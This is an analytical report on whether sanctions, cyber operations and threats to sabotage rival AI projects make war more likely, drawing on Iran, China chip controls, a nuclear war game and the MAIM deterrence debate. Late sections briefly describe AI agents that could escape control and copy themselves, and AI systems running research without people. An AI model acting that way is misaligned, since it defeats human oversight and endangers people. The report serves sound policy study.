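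One explanation for how sanctions can lead to war is that democratic leaders face pressure at home to choose sanctions that cost their own voters little. These sanctions don't impress the target. But the leaders have taken a public stand by imposing them, so if the target ignores the sanctions, the leaders look weak unless they go further.

As with the estimates of deaths, the trouble that led to the sanctions may be the real cause of the fighting that follows. Suppose there are 1,000 disputes, 200 of them serious and 800 mild. Fighting breaks out in 10% of the serious disputes and 1% of the mild ones, whether or not governments impose sanctions. Governments impose them in half of the serious disputes and an eighth of the mild ones, which is 100 of each. Fighting then breaks out in 5.5% of the disputes with sanctions and about 2% of those without, even though the sanctions have no effect.

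| | Serious disputes | Mild disputes | Outbreaks of fighting | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| With sanctions | 100 | 100 | 10 + 1 = 11 | 5.5% |
| Without sanctions | 100 | 700 | 10 + 7 = 17 | 2.1% |

In this example, fighting is more than two and a half times as common after sanctions, even though sanctions never cause it. Researchers can correct for things they can measure, such as the two countries' military strength or whether they have fought before. It is much harder to measure how angry the leaders are, or whether they have privately decided that force will be needed.

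*Sanctioning violence*, a later study, argues that countries under sanctions are also more likely to be attacked by states that had no part in imposing them, because sanctions mark the target as an outcast and make violence against it more acceptable. This is slightly better evidence that sanctions themselves do harm, since the attacker's motives may be unrelated to the original dispute. But a government sanctioned for invading one neighbour has often made enemies of the others too.

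Statistically, then, sanctions are a warning sign of war. They probably also make war more likely in some disputes, such as Japan's, but nobody has convincingly separated how much they raise the risk from how much they merely signal it.

### Can sanctions prevent a war?

Sanctions may sometimes prevent war. States start preventive wars to stop a rival from becoming stronger later. *Sanctions and Preventive War* (McCormack and Pascoe, 2017) argues that sanctions can remove the reason for such a war by slowing the rival's rise.

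Suppose a government has a 70% chance of winning a war today, but only 40% in five years because its rival is growing. Victory is worth 100 units, and the government loses 15 units by fighting, whether or not it wins. Fighting now is therefore worth 55 units to the government, and fighting later only 25. The rival could promise not to take advantage of its future strength, but nothing would force it to keep that promise. If sanctions slow the rival's growth so that the government's chance of victory falls only to 65%, fighting later is worth 50. The gap is now 5 units instead of 30, and a modest concession from the rival today could cover it.

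A study that counts only concessions would record such sanctions as failures, so the low success rates may omit some cases where sanctions prevented a war. McCormack and Pascoe support the argument with a formal model and two historical cases, which show that sanctions could work this way but not how often they do.

*Sanctions as a Tool for Peace*, a research summary from Peace Science Digest, says that moderate sanctions reduce the risk of war, while weak or overly destructive ones can increase it. Weak sanctions leave the rival growing as before. Very destructive ones give the target the problem Japan had, because a country that expects to be much weaker next year has its own reason to fight now. The safest sanctions would hold a rival roughly where it is, but the government imposing them can't be sure how severe they should be, and the target may see a slower rise as a decline.

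### Iran from 2025 to 2026

Iran's recent history is a difficult test because the fighting began before the UN sanctions returned. In June 2025 Israel attacked Iran's nuclear and military sites, and the United States bombed three nuclear sites. Britain, France and Germany started the process of restoring UN sanctions that August. They offered to postpone it if Iran let inspectors back in, accounted for its enriched uranium and resumed talks with Washington. Iran's response did not satisfy them, and the sanctions returned on 28 September.

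Iran had warned that the sanctions would end its inspection agreement from earlier that month, and in November it declared the agreement over. The sanctions therefore left foreign governments knowing less about the nuclear programme that worried them.

In late December, Iran's currency fell to a record low and shopkeepers in Tehran went on strike. Protests spread across the country, and in January 2026 the security forces killed thousands of people. President Trump threatened to intervene and sent more forces to the region. American and Iranian negotiators met in February, but at the end of the month the United States and Israel attacked. Iran's retaliation included the strikes on Gulf data centres.

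Scott Bessent, the American treasury secretary, credited American financial pressure with causing Iran's economic collapse and the protests that followed. He had an obvious interest in saying so. Corruption, bad banks and damage from the June war also contributed. American sanctions had been restricting Iran's oil sales and access to dollars since 2018, so the UN measures probably added much less, except by frightening people into selling Iran's currency.

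Sanctions therefore seem to have helped cause the war indirectly, by worsening an economic crisis that led to protests and a massacre. They were probably not the main cause, since Israel and the United States had already attacked once over the nuclear programme, and Trump cited it again in February, along with Iran's missiles. Japan struck first because it was running out of time, whereas Israel and the United States attacked Iran when it was weak, which is closer to the danger described in *Sanctioning violence*. Years of sanctions had also not removed the two countries' reasons for a preventive war.

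### Chips and rare earths

Mulder sees a parallel between 1941 and the controls on selling advanced chips to China. Japanese nationalists at the time complained of encirclement by America, Britain, China and the Dutch. The chip controls also depend on the Dutch, who make essential chipmaking machines, but Japan is now on the American side. Mulder told ChinaTalk that the two situations were not yet the same, but in a Hoover Institution interview he worried about an "escalatory spiral".

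The chip controls on China differ from the 1941 freeze on Japan in important ways. Data centres can use the same chips for years, while a navy burns its oil, so the controls don't give China a deadline for acting. China can still buy food and fuel. Conquest would also be less useful. Taiwan makes most of the world's advanced chips, but even an invader who captured its factories intact would need foreign machines, materials and engineers to run them. The controls look more like an attempt to slow a rising power than like the 1941 freeze, although China may not see them that way.

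So far China has retaliated with trade measures. In 2023, it began to require licences for exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips. In December 2024, it banned their sale to the United States, a day after the US government tightened its chip controls. In April 2025, it responded to new American tariffs by requiring export licences for seven rare earths, a group of metals used in powerful magnets for cars and missiles, and some carmakers soon had to stop production.

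The most serious exchange came that autumn. In late September the United States extended its export restrictions to companies at least half owned by firms on its blacklists. On 9 October China added five more rare earths to its controls and announced that some foreign-made goods would need a Chinese licence if Chinese rare earths made up as little as 0.1% of their value. Trump threatened an extra 100% tariff. Three weeks later he met President Xi Jinping in South Korea, and each side suspended its newest controls for a year.

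In this case, retaliation led to a truce. Each government had found something the other could not quickly replace, and both had a lot to lose. But the truce left the older controls on chips and rare earths in place and gave both countries a strong reason to find other suppliers.

On 16 October 2026, China proposed export controls on AI itself, covering 23 technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. The draft would cover deploying restricted models abroad but not using them through a website or app, according to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry*. It exempts technology that is already public. The commerce ministry said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. That may be true, but the controls would also give Beijing another way to retaliate.

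Mulder points out that reducing trade with China weakens the threat of American sanctions, which can deter China only as long as it depends on trade with the United States and its allies. If the United States and China replace what they buy from each other, each can more easily ignore the other's threats, and a war between them will cost less in lost trade.

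## Do cyber operations escalate conflicts?

Sanctions have helped to start at least one war, but the public record shows no case of a state using armed force against another in response to a cyber operation, even after saboteurs wrecked centrifuges in Iran and cut off electricity in Ukraine. Many experts still think a cyber operation could provoke an armed response, most likely in a crisis between nuclear powers, because each side would have to guess what an intruder meant to do.

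### How an intrusion could escalate

A government may have to break into a rival's computers to learn what the rival's hackers are planning. If the rival discovers this, it may respond with deeper intrusions of its own. Both governments may only be trying to protect themselves, but each looks more threatening to the other. Ben Buchanan called this the cybersecurity dilemma in his 2016 book of that name. Healey and Jervis (2020), in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability*, add that such a contest intensifies easily and is very hard to reverse.

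An intruder who is only spying can look like one preparing an attack. Acton (2020), in *Cyber Warfare & Inadvertent Escalation*, points out that it takes time to work out what malicious code can do, and in a crisis leaders may have to act before the experts have finished. Even code that can only collect information shows that the defences have failed, and someone could use the same weakness to install more harmful code.

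Cyber operations against networks that serve both nuclear and conventional forces are especially dangerous. The United States uses some systems for both, including systems that warn of an attack, and China and Russia may do so too. An operation meant to hamper conventional forces could therefore interfere with a country's ability to detect or respond to a nuclear attack. A government that fears losing the use of its nuclear weapons may feel pressure to threaten to use them, or even use them, while it still can. Acton notes that American policy explicitly kept open the option of responding with nuclear weapons to non-nuclear attacks on these systems.

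The victim may also blame the wrong country. In February 1998, while the United States was preparing to bomb Iraq, it discovered that someone had broken into its military networks. Officials assumed Iraq was responsible, but the culprits were teenagers from Canada, Israel and the United States.

Attackers can seldom test a cyber operation on the real target beforehand, so it can do more than they intended, as NotPetya may have done. A conflict can also escalate when no operation has taken place. If an old component in a warning system fails during a crisis, the operators may blame hackers, especially if they would otherwise be blamed themselves.

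### The same intrusion from both sides

Suppose two nuclear-armed countries, Northland and Southland, are in a dispute over an island. Northland's spies get into a communications network that Southland's army uses. They want to know whether Southland is about to invade the island, and they don't plan to damage anything. They don't realise that the network also carries warnings of missile attacks.

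| What happens | How Northland sees it | How Southland sees it |
|---|---|---|
| Southland finds the intruder | Northland doesn't know | Someone can read our missile warnings and may be able to block them |
| Southland moves its missile launchers out of their bases | They are getting ready to fire | We are making sure nobody can destroy them on the ground |
| Northland puts its bombers on alert | We are taking a sensible precaution | They broke into our warning system, and now they are preparing to attack |

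Southland can't tell spying from preparation for an attack by examining the intrusion, so it has to judge by the circumstances. It might put the chance of an attack at 1% in a quiet year, but it puts it at 30% during the dispute. Losing the launchers in their bases would be a loss of 100 units, so the expected loss from leaving them there is 1 unit in the quiet year and 30 during the dispute. Moving them means a loss of 5 units in money and alarm, so the same intrusion leads Southland to move them only during the dispute.

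Acton recommends that only a head of government should approve operations against another country's nuclear command systems, and that planners should always offer an alternative that avoids those systems. These recommendations are sensible, but they would not have helped Northland, because its spies thought they were in an ordinary army network.

### Why escalation has been rare

In the record compiled by Valeriano, Jensen and Maness, states tend to respond only to lower-level incidents. They usually respond tit for tat, to stop the intrusion rather than to gain the upper hand. Similarly, in Kostyuk and Zhukov's data from Ukraine, bursts of cyber attacks had no discernible effect on the physical fighting. Perhaps the closest case to an exception came in May 2019, when Israel bombed a building that it said Hamas's hackers were using, but Hamas is not a state and the two sides were already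 exchanging fire.

These records omit whatever governments have kept secret, which may include retaliation. But few bombings could stay secret, so the finding that states have not responded with armed force is more reliable than the finding that their responses in cyberspace were mild.

Lonergan and Lonergan argue in *Escalation Dynamics in Cyberspace* that the features that make cyber operations poor tools of coercion also make them poor tools of escalation. Secrecy gives both sides time to calm down, because a government that can plausibly deny an attack, or deny having suffered one, is under less pressure to act. Damaging a network can also mean losing the chance to spy on it. In an earlier article, which Healey and Jervis summarise, they also argued that an operation may not be ready when a crisis begins, that its effects are uncertain and often limited, and that using it shows the victim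 which weakness to fix. The Lonergans make an exception for operations that affect nuclear command.

Governments sometimes choose cyber operations to avoid violence. In June 2019, after Iran shot down an American drone, President Trump cancelled airstrikes that might have killed about 150 people. He allowed an operation against Iranian computer systems instead, and Iran did not respond with force.

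Survey experiments suggest that voters also see cyber attacks as less serious than other attacks. Kreps and Schneider (2019) described attacks on the United States to Americans, keeping the damage the same but varying the means. People were much less willing to retaliate with force after a cyber attack, even if it destroyed a power plant. *Responding to Uncertainty*, a later paper on retaliation, notes that the reason is unclear.

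The public shows less restraint when cyber attacks kill people. In *Cyber Terrorism and Public Support for Retaliation*, Shandler, Gross and colleagues (2021) showed 2,028 people in the United States, Britain and Israel television news reports of cyber and conventional terrorist attacks. Cyber attacks produced strong support for military retaliation only when they killed people. The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) describes an experiment by Leal and Musgrave in which Americans wanted harsher responses as the harm grew and treated billions of dollars in damage much like several deaths.

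These results are consistent, because people can be less angry about a deadly cyber attack than about an equally deadly bomb and still want to retaliate for both. But the public doesn't decide whether to retaliate, and political leaders know things that a news report leaves out. Healey and Jervis also see a danger in the public's restraint, because an attacker that expects little response to a cyber attack has more reason to try one.

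### A war game about nuclear command

War games are one of the few ways to study cyber operations against nuclear command, because there is no public record of real cases. *Hacking Nuclear Stability* (Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer, 2023) describes a war game with 580 players in 115 teams. Each team of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed state whose equally strong neighbour had seized part of its territory. In a second, more severe scenario, the neighbour invaded and was considering using nuclear weapons first.

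The researchers randomly divided the teams into four groups. Teams in the first group had a cyber weapon that would probably stop the neighbour from launching its nuclear weapons for a time. Teams in the second learned that the neighbour had such a weapon. In the third group, teams had the weapon and learned that the neighbour had one too, and in the fourth, teams had no such weapon and were not told that the neighbour had one.

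| Team's situation | Put nuclear forces on alert in the milder crisis | Used nuclear weapons in the severe crisis |
|---|---|---|
| Had the cyber weapon, and its own forces were safe | 41% | 21% |
| Had the cyber weapon, but so did the neighbour | 38% | 11% |
| Only the neighbour had the cyber weapon | 28% | 0% |
| Neither side had it | 28% | 0% |

The danger came from teams that could disable the neighbour's nuclear forces. Many saw a chance to destroy its nuclear weapons while it couldn't fire them, and they combined the cyber weapon with air strikes or special forces. Fear did not make teams strike first, and many players whose own nuclear forces were at risk said the risk had made them more cautious, partly because they doubted that their weapons would work. Players were also overconfident, tending to trust the cyber weapon and play down the threat even though the researchers had described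 both in nearly identical, uncertain terms. In the severe crisis, over 30% of the teams without the cyber weapon included one in their plans anyway.

Fear did lead some teams to make sure they could still retaliate by giving junior commanders the power to launch nuclear weapons or proposing to automate the launch decision. One team told its commanders to retaliate with nuclear weapons if a cyber attack on its command system succeeded. Under that order, a false alarm or a misread intrusion could have started a nuclear war.

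If the groups were about equal in size, about nine teams used nuclear weapons, and all of them had the cyber weapon. That is very unlikely to be chance, although the difference between 21% and 11% comes from only about three teams. The percentages are a poor guide to the real risk because the researchers deliberately made the weapon much better than any a state is likely to have, the teams never faced an opponent who could respond, and only about one player in six was a nuclear expert. The overconfidence seems most likely to carry over to real crises, because the players brought it to the game.

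The danger also depends on how a country builds its command system. Schneider (2026), in *Cyber Operations and Nuclear Stability*, argues that a highly centralised network can encourage deliberate escalation, because one successful operation might disable much of it. Complex networks that mix nuclear and non-nuclear functions make inadvertent escalation more likely. Separate networks with several independent ways to send an order should reduce both risks, though they are more expensive and less efficient.

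### Calm in quiet times, dangerous in a crisis

To reconcile the reassuring record with these fears, Healey and Jervis argue that cyber operations calm a rivalry when both sides want to avoid a fight, because such operations let leaders act without killing anyone. In an acute crisis, they argue, the same operations can make war more likely.

Three things could bring about the change. Years of increasingly aggressive operations could eventually provoke a crisis. A crisis over something else could make governments willing to attempt operations they would avoid in calmer times. Most seriously, a government that expects war may want to strike first, because surprise matters a great deal and the other side could fix the weakness the attack exploits at any moment. Healey and Jervis compare this to the mobilisation timetables of 1914, which pressured governments to move before their rivals.

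Healey and Jervis support the first point with the growth of American military cyber forces, from 25 people in 1998 to more than 900 in 2011 and at least 6,200 in 2018. Operations have also become more damaging. Some of this growth must reflect the spread of computers, but they argue that states have also taken more risks with familiar methods. For example, Russia used ordinary techniques to hack emails before the 2016 American election, but publishing them to influence the vote was new.

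Since 2018, the United States has tried to make cyberspace more stable by constantly disrupting its adversaries' operations. In *Persistent Engagement and the Illusion of Cyber Equilibrium*, Healey and Snyder (2026) argue that this may hurt adversaries but is unlikely to produce long-term stability. The claim about crises is harder to check, because there have been few serious crises between major cyber powers. The claim fits the war game well, since no team used nuclear weapons in the milder scenario. But its basic logic is the same as in the example of Northland and Southland and doesn't depend on the game.

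### Iran, Britain and the United States in 2026

Cyber operations have recently accompanied open force. American commanders said they used them in the Caracas raid in January 2026, and Trinkunas and Lin (2026) cite a report that US Cyber Command supported strikes on Iran's nuclear facilities. The cyber operations did not cause the fighting, because leaders had already decided to use force. But the operations may have made force more attractive by making it look safer, as the cyber weapon did in the war game.

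Iran stepped up its cyber attacks after the United States and Israel began bombing it in February. In July, attacks that American agencies blamed on Iran affected water systems in 12 American states. They caused flooding and loss of water pressure, and some authorities told people to boil their drinking water, according to The Next Web's *Iran-linked hackers shut down a UK power plant for four days* (2026).

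In the same month, a cyber attack shut down a small British power plant for four days. The public learned of it only in August, when the Telegraph reported that hackers linked to Iran were responsible. The plant was probably one of the dozens that run for a few hours a week when demand is high or the wind drops. The energy minister, Michael Shanks, said "nobody lost power", according to The Jerusalem Post. The rules on reporting cyber incidents did not cover a plant this small, so similar attacks could easily be missing from the records researchers use.

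Iran was probably responsible, but Britain has not publicly blamed it for the attack on this plant. The government confirmed the incident in August without blaming anyone. On 9 December the security minister, Dan Jarvis, said that Iranian state actors were "highly likely" to have attacked industrial devices around the world in July, disrupting a British company. In British intelligence assessments, "highly likely" normally means a chance of about 80% to 90%. Jarvis didn't name the company, and *Britain says Iran highly likely behind cyberattack on UK company* (Sandle, 2026) reports that it was not immediately clear whether he meant the power plant. His date and description match the incident at the plant. Iran has rejected earlier British accusations as unfounded.

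The British government's first response was defensive. Officials briefed the heads of energy companies and wrote to firms with advice, according to The National's *UK energy alert issued after Iranian cyber attack on power plant* (2026). In December, Jarvis announced £2.5 billion over four years for offensive cyber capabilities. He promised to "impose severe costs on those that cause us harm", covertly as well as openly, according to ABC News' *UK says Iranian state actors likely carried out July cyberattack* (2026). Britain has announced no military response to the attack.

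The attack didn't win Iran any visible concession either. Britain was letting American aircraft fly what it called defensive missions from British bases, and Iran had said that any base used against it was a legitimate target. Britain extended the arrangement in August, according to The Irish Times' *Iran-linked hackers accused of cyberattack that shut down British power plant* (2026). Britain's mild response also didn't stop attacks on Europe. France blamed Iranian hackers for attacks on supermarket refrigerators in several countries in October and November.

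On 24 August, the United States sanctioned at least six men whom it accused of hacking for Iran's intelligence ministry (Greig, 2026, *US sanctions Iranian cyber actors as UK discloses power plant attack*). It had charged four of them the week before over break-ins to email accounts, so these measures were not simply a response to the attacks on water systems.

These events weakly support both halves of Healey and Jervis's argument. Iran became more aggressive in cyberspace once it was at war. In July 2025, a British parliamentary committee had said that Britain was not a top priority for Iranian attacks but that this could change rapidly, and it did. Britain responded with restraint, but the attack had done it very little harm. American restraint is harder to judge, because the United States was already bombing Iran for other reasons.

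### What AI changes

AI has made software flaws much easier to find. Clubic's *Twice as many security flaws recorded in 2026 as in 2025* reports that more than 100,000 had been recorded in 2026 by mid-November, over twice the total for 2025. The security firm VulnCheck credits AI with most of the increase. Attackers still exploit only about 1.4% of recorded flaws, but that is now about 1,400 flaws a year, at least twice as many as before.

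The number of capable attackers probably matters more for escalation than the number of software flaws. In August, five American agencies warned that attackers were using AI-written code against water, manufacturing and energy sites. If small groups can do what once required a large intelligence agency, a victim will have more suspects and less reason to assume that a sophisticated attack came from a major power. A government in a hurry may still assume that a state was responsible, as American officials did about Iraq in 1998.

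AI could either increase or reduce the pressure to strike early. If defenders use it to fix flaws quickly, an attacker with secret access to a rival's network may want to act before that access disappears. But an attacker that can use AI to find another way in quickly has less reason to hurry. AI might also help victims work out sooner whether an intruder can only read their messages or can also block them. In the example above, knowing this sooner could have persuaded Southland to leave its launchers where they were.

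Letting AI decide when to attack would be more dangerous than leaving the decision to people. *Military AI Cyber Agents (MAICAs) Constitute a Global Threat to Critical Infrastructure* (Dubber and Lazar, 2025) argues that states have strong reasons to build AI agents that conduct cyber operations on their own, and to deploy them before testing them fully. A small country might want an agent that would retaliate automatically if an enemy killed or cut off its leaders. States would probably design these agents to attack services such as electricity, fuel and water, because threatening those services is a powerful means of coercion. An agent that escaped control could copy itself and would never run out of fuel or ammunition, so it might do far more damage than a runaway drone.

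In 2025, Dubber and Lazar found no public evidence that anyone had deployed a fully autonomous agent of this kind. But some players in the war game were willing to automate even a nuclear launch when they feared losing control of their weapons, so governments may not always keep a person in charge of cyber operations.

### Few operations have threatened anything vital

The main weakness of the evidence is that past operations rarely threatened anything a great power considers vital. Of the 272 operations between rivals that Valeriano and Jensen counted, 148 were espionage. Some of the most destructive operations hit countries that had little to gain from escalating, such as Iran, the target of Stuxnet, or that were already fighting the attacker, such as Ukraine.

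A long run of harmless cases can therefore be misleading. If something has never happened in *n* similar and independent cases, the highest probability that is still plausible, at the usual 95% level, is

**1 − 0.05^(1/n)**

If none of 272 operations drew an armed response, the risk of one is plausibly no higher than about 1.1% per operation, which is reassuring. But if only five of those operations had threatened something vital, the risk from an operation of that kind could plausibly be as high as 45%, and the other 267 cases would be little help in estimating it.

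Fischerkeller similarly argues in the Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber operations during militarized crises?* that no one has experience of cyber operations in a military crisis between two nuclear-armed equals. According to a paper from the Institute for Defense Analyses, an American research centre, the studies used to support the claim that cyber operations calm such crises were not designed to test that claim. Healey and Jervis also suspect that states showed restraint in cyberspace because they were avoiding war in general during the fairly peaceful decades after 1991. If so, that restraint may not survive a more dangerous period. A government that regards its leading AI project as vital might respond to an attack on it very differently than Britain did to the loss of a power plant, which hardly anyone noticed.

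## Would threats against AI projects prevent a race or start a war?

Threats to sabotage AI projects might slow a race by some months, but they seem unlikely to stop a great power determined to build superintelligence (AI far better than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks). They could also start a war, most likely if secret sabotage failed and governments turned to missiles. No government is known to have tried to halt a rival's AI project this way, so the debate relies on argument and analogy more than on evidence.

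One of the two main proposals describes a standoff between rivals that requires no signed agreement, and the other is a draft treaty that would let its members use force.

### Sabotage as the default

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang argue that Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) is how governments will behave anyway. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, an American non-profit. Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Wang ran the data company Scale AI at the time.

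In their view, a government has reason to fear a rival that is close to superintelligence. The rival may use it to build weapons that nobody can resist, or even to find a way to disable other countries' nuclear forces, or it may lose control of it and put everyone in danger. Waiting is therefore risky, and the huge data centres that train leading models are hard to hide or protect. A government that understands this should expect others to wreck its project before it is finished, so it has less reason to start.

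They most want to deter an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds the next. A lead of a few months could then become overwhelming.

The sabotage would escalate in steps:

- espionage, to learn what the rival is doing
- covert sabotage, which slows the project or makes the resulting AI worse
- open cyber attacks that visibly disrupt a data centre or its power supply
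- physical attacks on data centres
- wider hostilities, including threats to things that have nothing to do with AI

Each step gives the rival a chance to back down before the next, and Hendrycks and his co-authors think physical attacks would probably be unnecessary. As safeguards, they propose that governments tell each other which projects they would consider intolerable, and build data centres far from cities so that an attack would kill fewer people. They also propose using the threat of sabotage to obtain inspections, which would show whether a data centre was running a recursion or an ordinary chatbot.

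### A treaty that permits force

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) thinks that superintelligence built with present methods would kill everyone. It has drafted a treaty to halt development until somebody can build superintelligence safely. Article XII sets out what members may do if they have credible evidence that anyone, inside or outside the treaty, is developing superintelligence or about to start.

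Members should normally begin with economic sanctions, asset restrictions, visa bans or an appeal to the UN Security Council. If those fail, or if there is no time for them, a member may take "Protective Actions", which include cyber operations, seizing AI chips and using military force to destroy them. The member must publicly explain what it is attacking and what would end the attack, and it may not use the attack to take territory or change a regime. Its obligation to limit harm to civilians is fairly weak, because it applies only "wherever practical, subject to mission requirements".

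Members also agree not to treat such an attack as aggression or retaliate against it. The treaty's Executive Council reviews each attack but doesn't have to approve it beforehand, so a single government can decide that the evidence is credible and act on it.

### Would anyone see the danger in time?

Both proposals depend on governments knowing what their rivals are doing. In AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025), the political scientist Jason Ross Arnold doubts that they can know this. Spies can count chips and data centres, but a better algorithm may matter as much and leaves little physical evidence. DeepSeek's R1 model, for example, surprised senior American officials. Progress may also come in bursts and be spread across many laboratories. Spying on a rival's work can also easily turn into stealing it.

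False alarms could be common even with good intelligence. Imagine 100 unusually large AI projects, five of which are real attempts at a recursion. Spies identify four of the five but also raise the alarm about ten of the 95 harmless projects. Ten of the 14 alarms are therefore false, and one real attempt goes unnoticed. A government that attacks after every alarm will usually attack something harmless, such as a new national cloud service.

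Arnold also fears a spiral in which each side thinks the other is about to attack and therefore attacks first. Three RAND researchers, Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr, made a similar criticism in an essay, warning of "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror". Mazarr quotes the passage in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) give the fullest reply to the critics in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*. They accept that poor visibility makes conflict more likely, but blame the race itself. They argue that frightened governments would spy, guess and perhaps attack even if nobody had named the practice, and that MAIM would at least add communication and inspections. They also say that, in most projections, AI systems that develop better AI would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to respond.

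This is a reasonable argument for talks and inspections, but a weaker one for threats. In MIRI's *Refining MAIM*, David Abecassis points out that the reasoning is circular. A government needs inspections to know when a rival has gone too far, yet it is supposed to get those inspections by threatening to attack when the rival goes too far. It could avoid this by threatening something else, such as ordinary data centres or trade, but that would be much broader coercion. Hendrycks and Khoja would start with ordinary espionage and add inspections later. That might work against American companies, whose security has been lax, but it would be harder against Chinese ones, which Arnold thinks are more difficult to infiltrate.

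### Where is the red line?

A nuclear launch is unmistakable, but AI research becomes automated gradually, so a government that wants to avoid provoking its rivals can take many small steps, none of which seems worth starting a war over. Wildeford and Delaney call this the "salami slicing problem" in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, and Abecassis raises it too. For instance, a model that is good at programming is probably also good at AI research, even if its developers only wanted to sell it to programmers.

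If the red line is research with no people involved, a laboratory can come very close to it while keeping a few people in charge. This is already a practical problem. Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2026) say in *Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* that AI agents now have a crucial role in AI engineering and that a self-reinforcing cycle may be in its early stages.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a threat can deter without a precise threshold. American generals have indicated that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on vital infrastructure could bring a nuclear response. They have not said how destructive it would have to be, but nobody has tested the threshold by taking down the American power grid. Laws also rely on vague words such as "reasonable". If a rival still misunderstands, a state can use a small act of sabotage to signal that the rival has gone too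 far.

These comparisons help less than they seem to. Everyone would notice a national blackout, so only the response is vague, whereas with AI the two sides may disagree about whether anything has happened. Vague laws work because courts decide what they mean, and no court could do that for Washington and Beijing. Sabotage is also a poor way to communicate a threshold, since the victim may mistake it for the start of a larger attack or not notice it.

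Abecassis would put the red line much earlier, at the production of advanced chips or their concentration in large data centres. Inspectors can count chips, and a government that crossed this line would still be some way from superintelligence. MIRI's treaty takes the same approach. But early limits would also hold back useful AI, and two rivals would have to accept that loss before either was sure of the danger.

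### Is losing a project worse than giving it up?

Most threats involve some additional harm, but the early steps of MAIM would only make the AI project fail, which is deterrence by denial. Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr object that a government loses about as much by giving up its project as by having it sabotaged, so it may as well try.

The strength of this objection depends on how reliable the sabotage would be. Suppose superintelligence is worth 100 units to a government and the attempt costs 20. If sabotage stops 90% of such projects, the attempt is worth 0.1 × 100 − 20 = −10, and the government is better off not trying. If sabotage stops only 70%, the attempt is worth +10. If the data centres already exist, so that carrying on costs only 5 units, sabotage has to work more than 95% of the time to deter the government.

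Past sabotage has been much less reliable than that. Abecassis notes that even Stuxnet probably affected only about 11% of the centrifuges it could have reached. Developers can restore an earlier saved version of a model, repair their equipment and continue. In the tabletop exercises he has seen, the American and Chinese teams often slowed each other's AI projects through sabotage but never stopped them. These exercises are a small sample and only games, but the results are consistent with Iran, where sabotage caused delays.

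Abecassis argues that if sabotage only delays a project, the threat has to include punishment, such as attacks on targets unrelated to AI. MAIM's highest step already allows such attacks, which are much more dangerous than destroying a computer.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that MAIM could be useful even against a government that refuses to stop. Threats aimed at the riskiest methods might push it towards safer ones. Protecting its data centres would take money and time away from research. If it ignored every warning and kept building its defences, other governments would know its intentions and could consider "sober next steps".

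MAIM doesn't have to prevent superintelligence forever to be worth something, and a slower or safer project is an improvement. But the phrase "sober next steps" doesn't address the hardest part of the problem, which is what to do about a government that will not stop. Its rivals would still have to choose between going to war and accepting the project, which is the choice MAIM was meant to avoid.

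### When only missiles are left

A government that expected sabotage could move its AI projects underground, spread the work across many sites or improve its computer security until hackers could do little damage. Its rival would then have to use physical force or give up. Hendrycks and colleagues think such protection would be impractical, because an underground site on this scale would take years longer to build, cost far more and be very hard to cool. Spies and saboteurs could still reach it, most easily during construction. Hendrycks and Khoja add that the supply of the best chips is fragile enough for a powerful state to block it for months or years.

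Mazarr thinks that neither the United States nor China could hit the hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without nuclear weapons. Mazarr and those who disagree with him may both be partly right. Destroying the few largest training sites would probably cause a serious delay, but a country with hundreds of other data centres could move some of the work to them.

Delaney, in *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, points out that China seems unable to launch a long-range missile at the United States in a way that would show it carried no nuclear warhead. American leaders would have minutes to decide whether a strike on a data centre was the start of a nuclear war. Even a cyber attack might be too risky, according to Wildeford and Delaney, because the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging one with nuclear weapons. A government that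 threatens such retaliation can therefore deter rivals from using sabotage to stop its AI project.

Hendrycks and Khoja think comparing MAIM to nuclear deterrence is unhelpful. Nuclear deterrence threatens retaliation after an attack, whereas MAIM works by acting first. They liken MAIM to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme, a comparison they made five months before the larger war of 2026. Iran had no nuclear weapons to deter its attackers, so a similar campaign against China or the United States would be even more dangerous.

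Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint* that experts disagree dramatically about how likely a great power is to start a war over AI. They put Hendrycks and his co-authors at the high end of the range and a 2025 study led by Zachary Burdette at the low end. Burdette also wrote a RAND working paper with Hiwot Demelash, *The Risks of Preventive Attack in the Race for Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, on the conditions that might tempt a state to attack.

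Rendall and colleagues cite that paper when they say it is hard to imagine either China or the United States attacking the other over research that looks harmless. Leaders may dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they can't be sure that an attack would work. But the United States risked nuclear war over Soviet missiles in Cuba, and Rendall and colleagues think a government might take a similar risk if a rival's AI was clearly improving itself very quickly. They also worry that tension over AI chips could make war over Taiwan, already a source of dispute, more likely.

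The risk of war is probably low while superintelligence remains theoretical, but it could rise quickly if a government saw convincing evidence that a rival was about to build it. The idea of a strike has also become less far-fetched. In 2026 the American analyst Jacob Stokes wrote that the United States should consider striking Chinese data centres if China came unexpectedly close to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that matches people at most cognitive tasks.

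Russia may be the hardest country to fit into the theory. It has no leading AI project, so it has less to lose if countries sabotage each other's projects. Hendrycks and Khoja accept that a country in this position might prefer a preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals or stealing their models.

### Delaney's estimate

Delaney put numbers on the argument, for a case in which the United States leads and China tries to stop it. He estimated three probabilities:

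- There is a 70% chance that China will expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone develops superintelligence.
- If it does, there is a 60% chance that China will attack American AI projects and delay them by at least six months.
- If that happens, there is a 60% chance that the United States will back down rather than risk a world war.

Multiplying them gives

**0.7 × 0.6 × 0.6 = 0.252**

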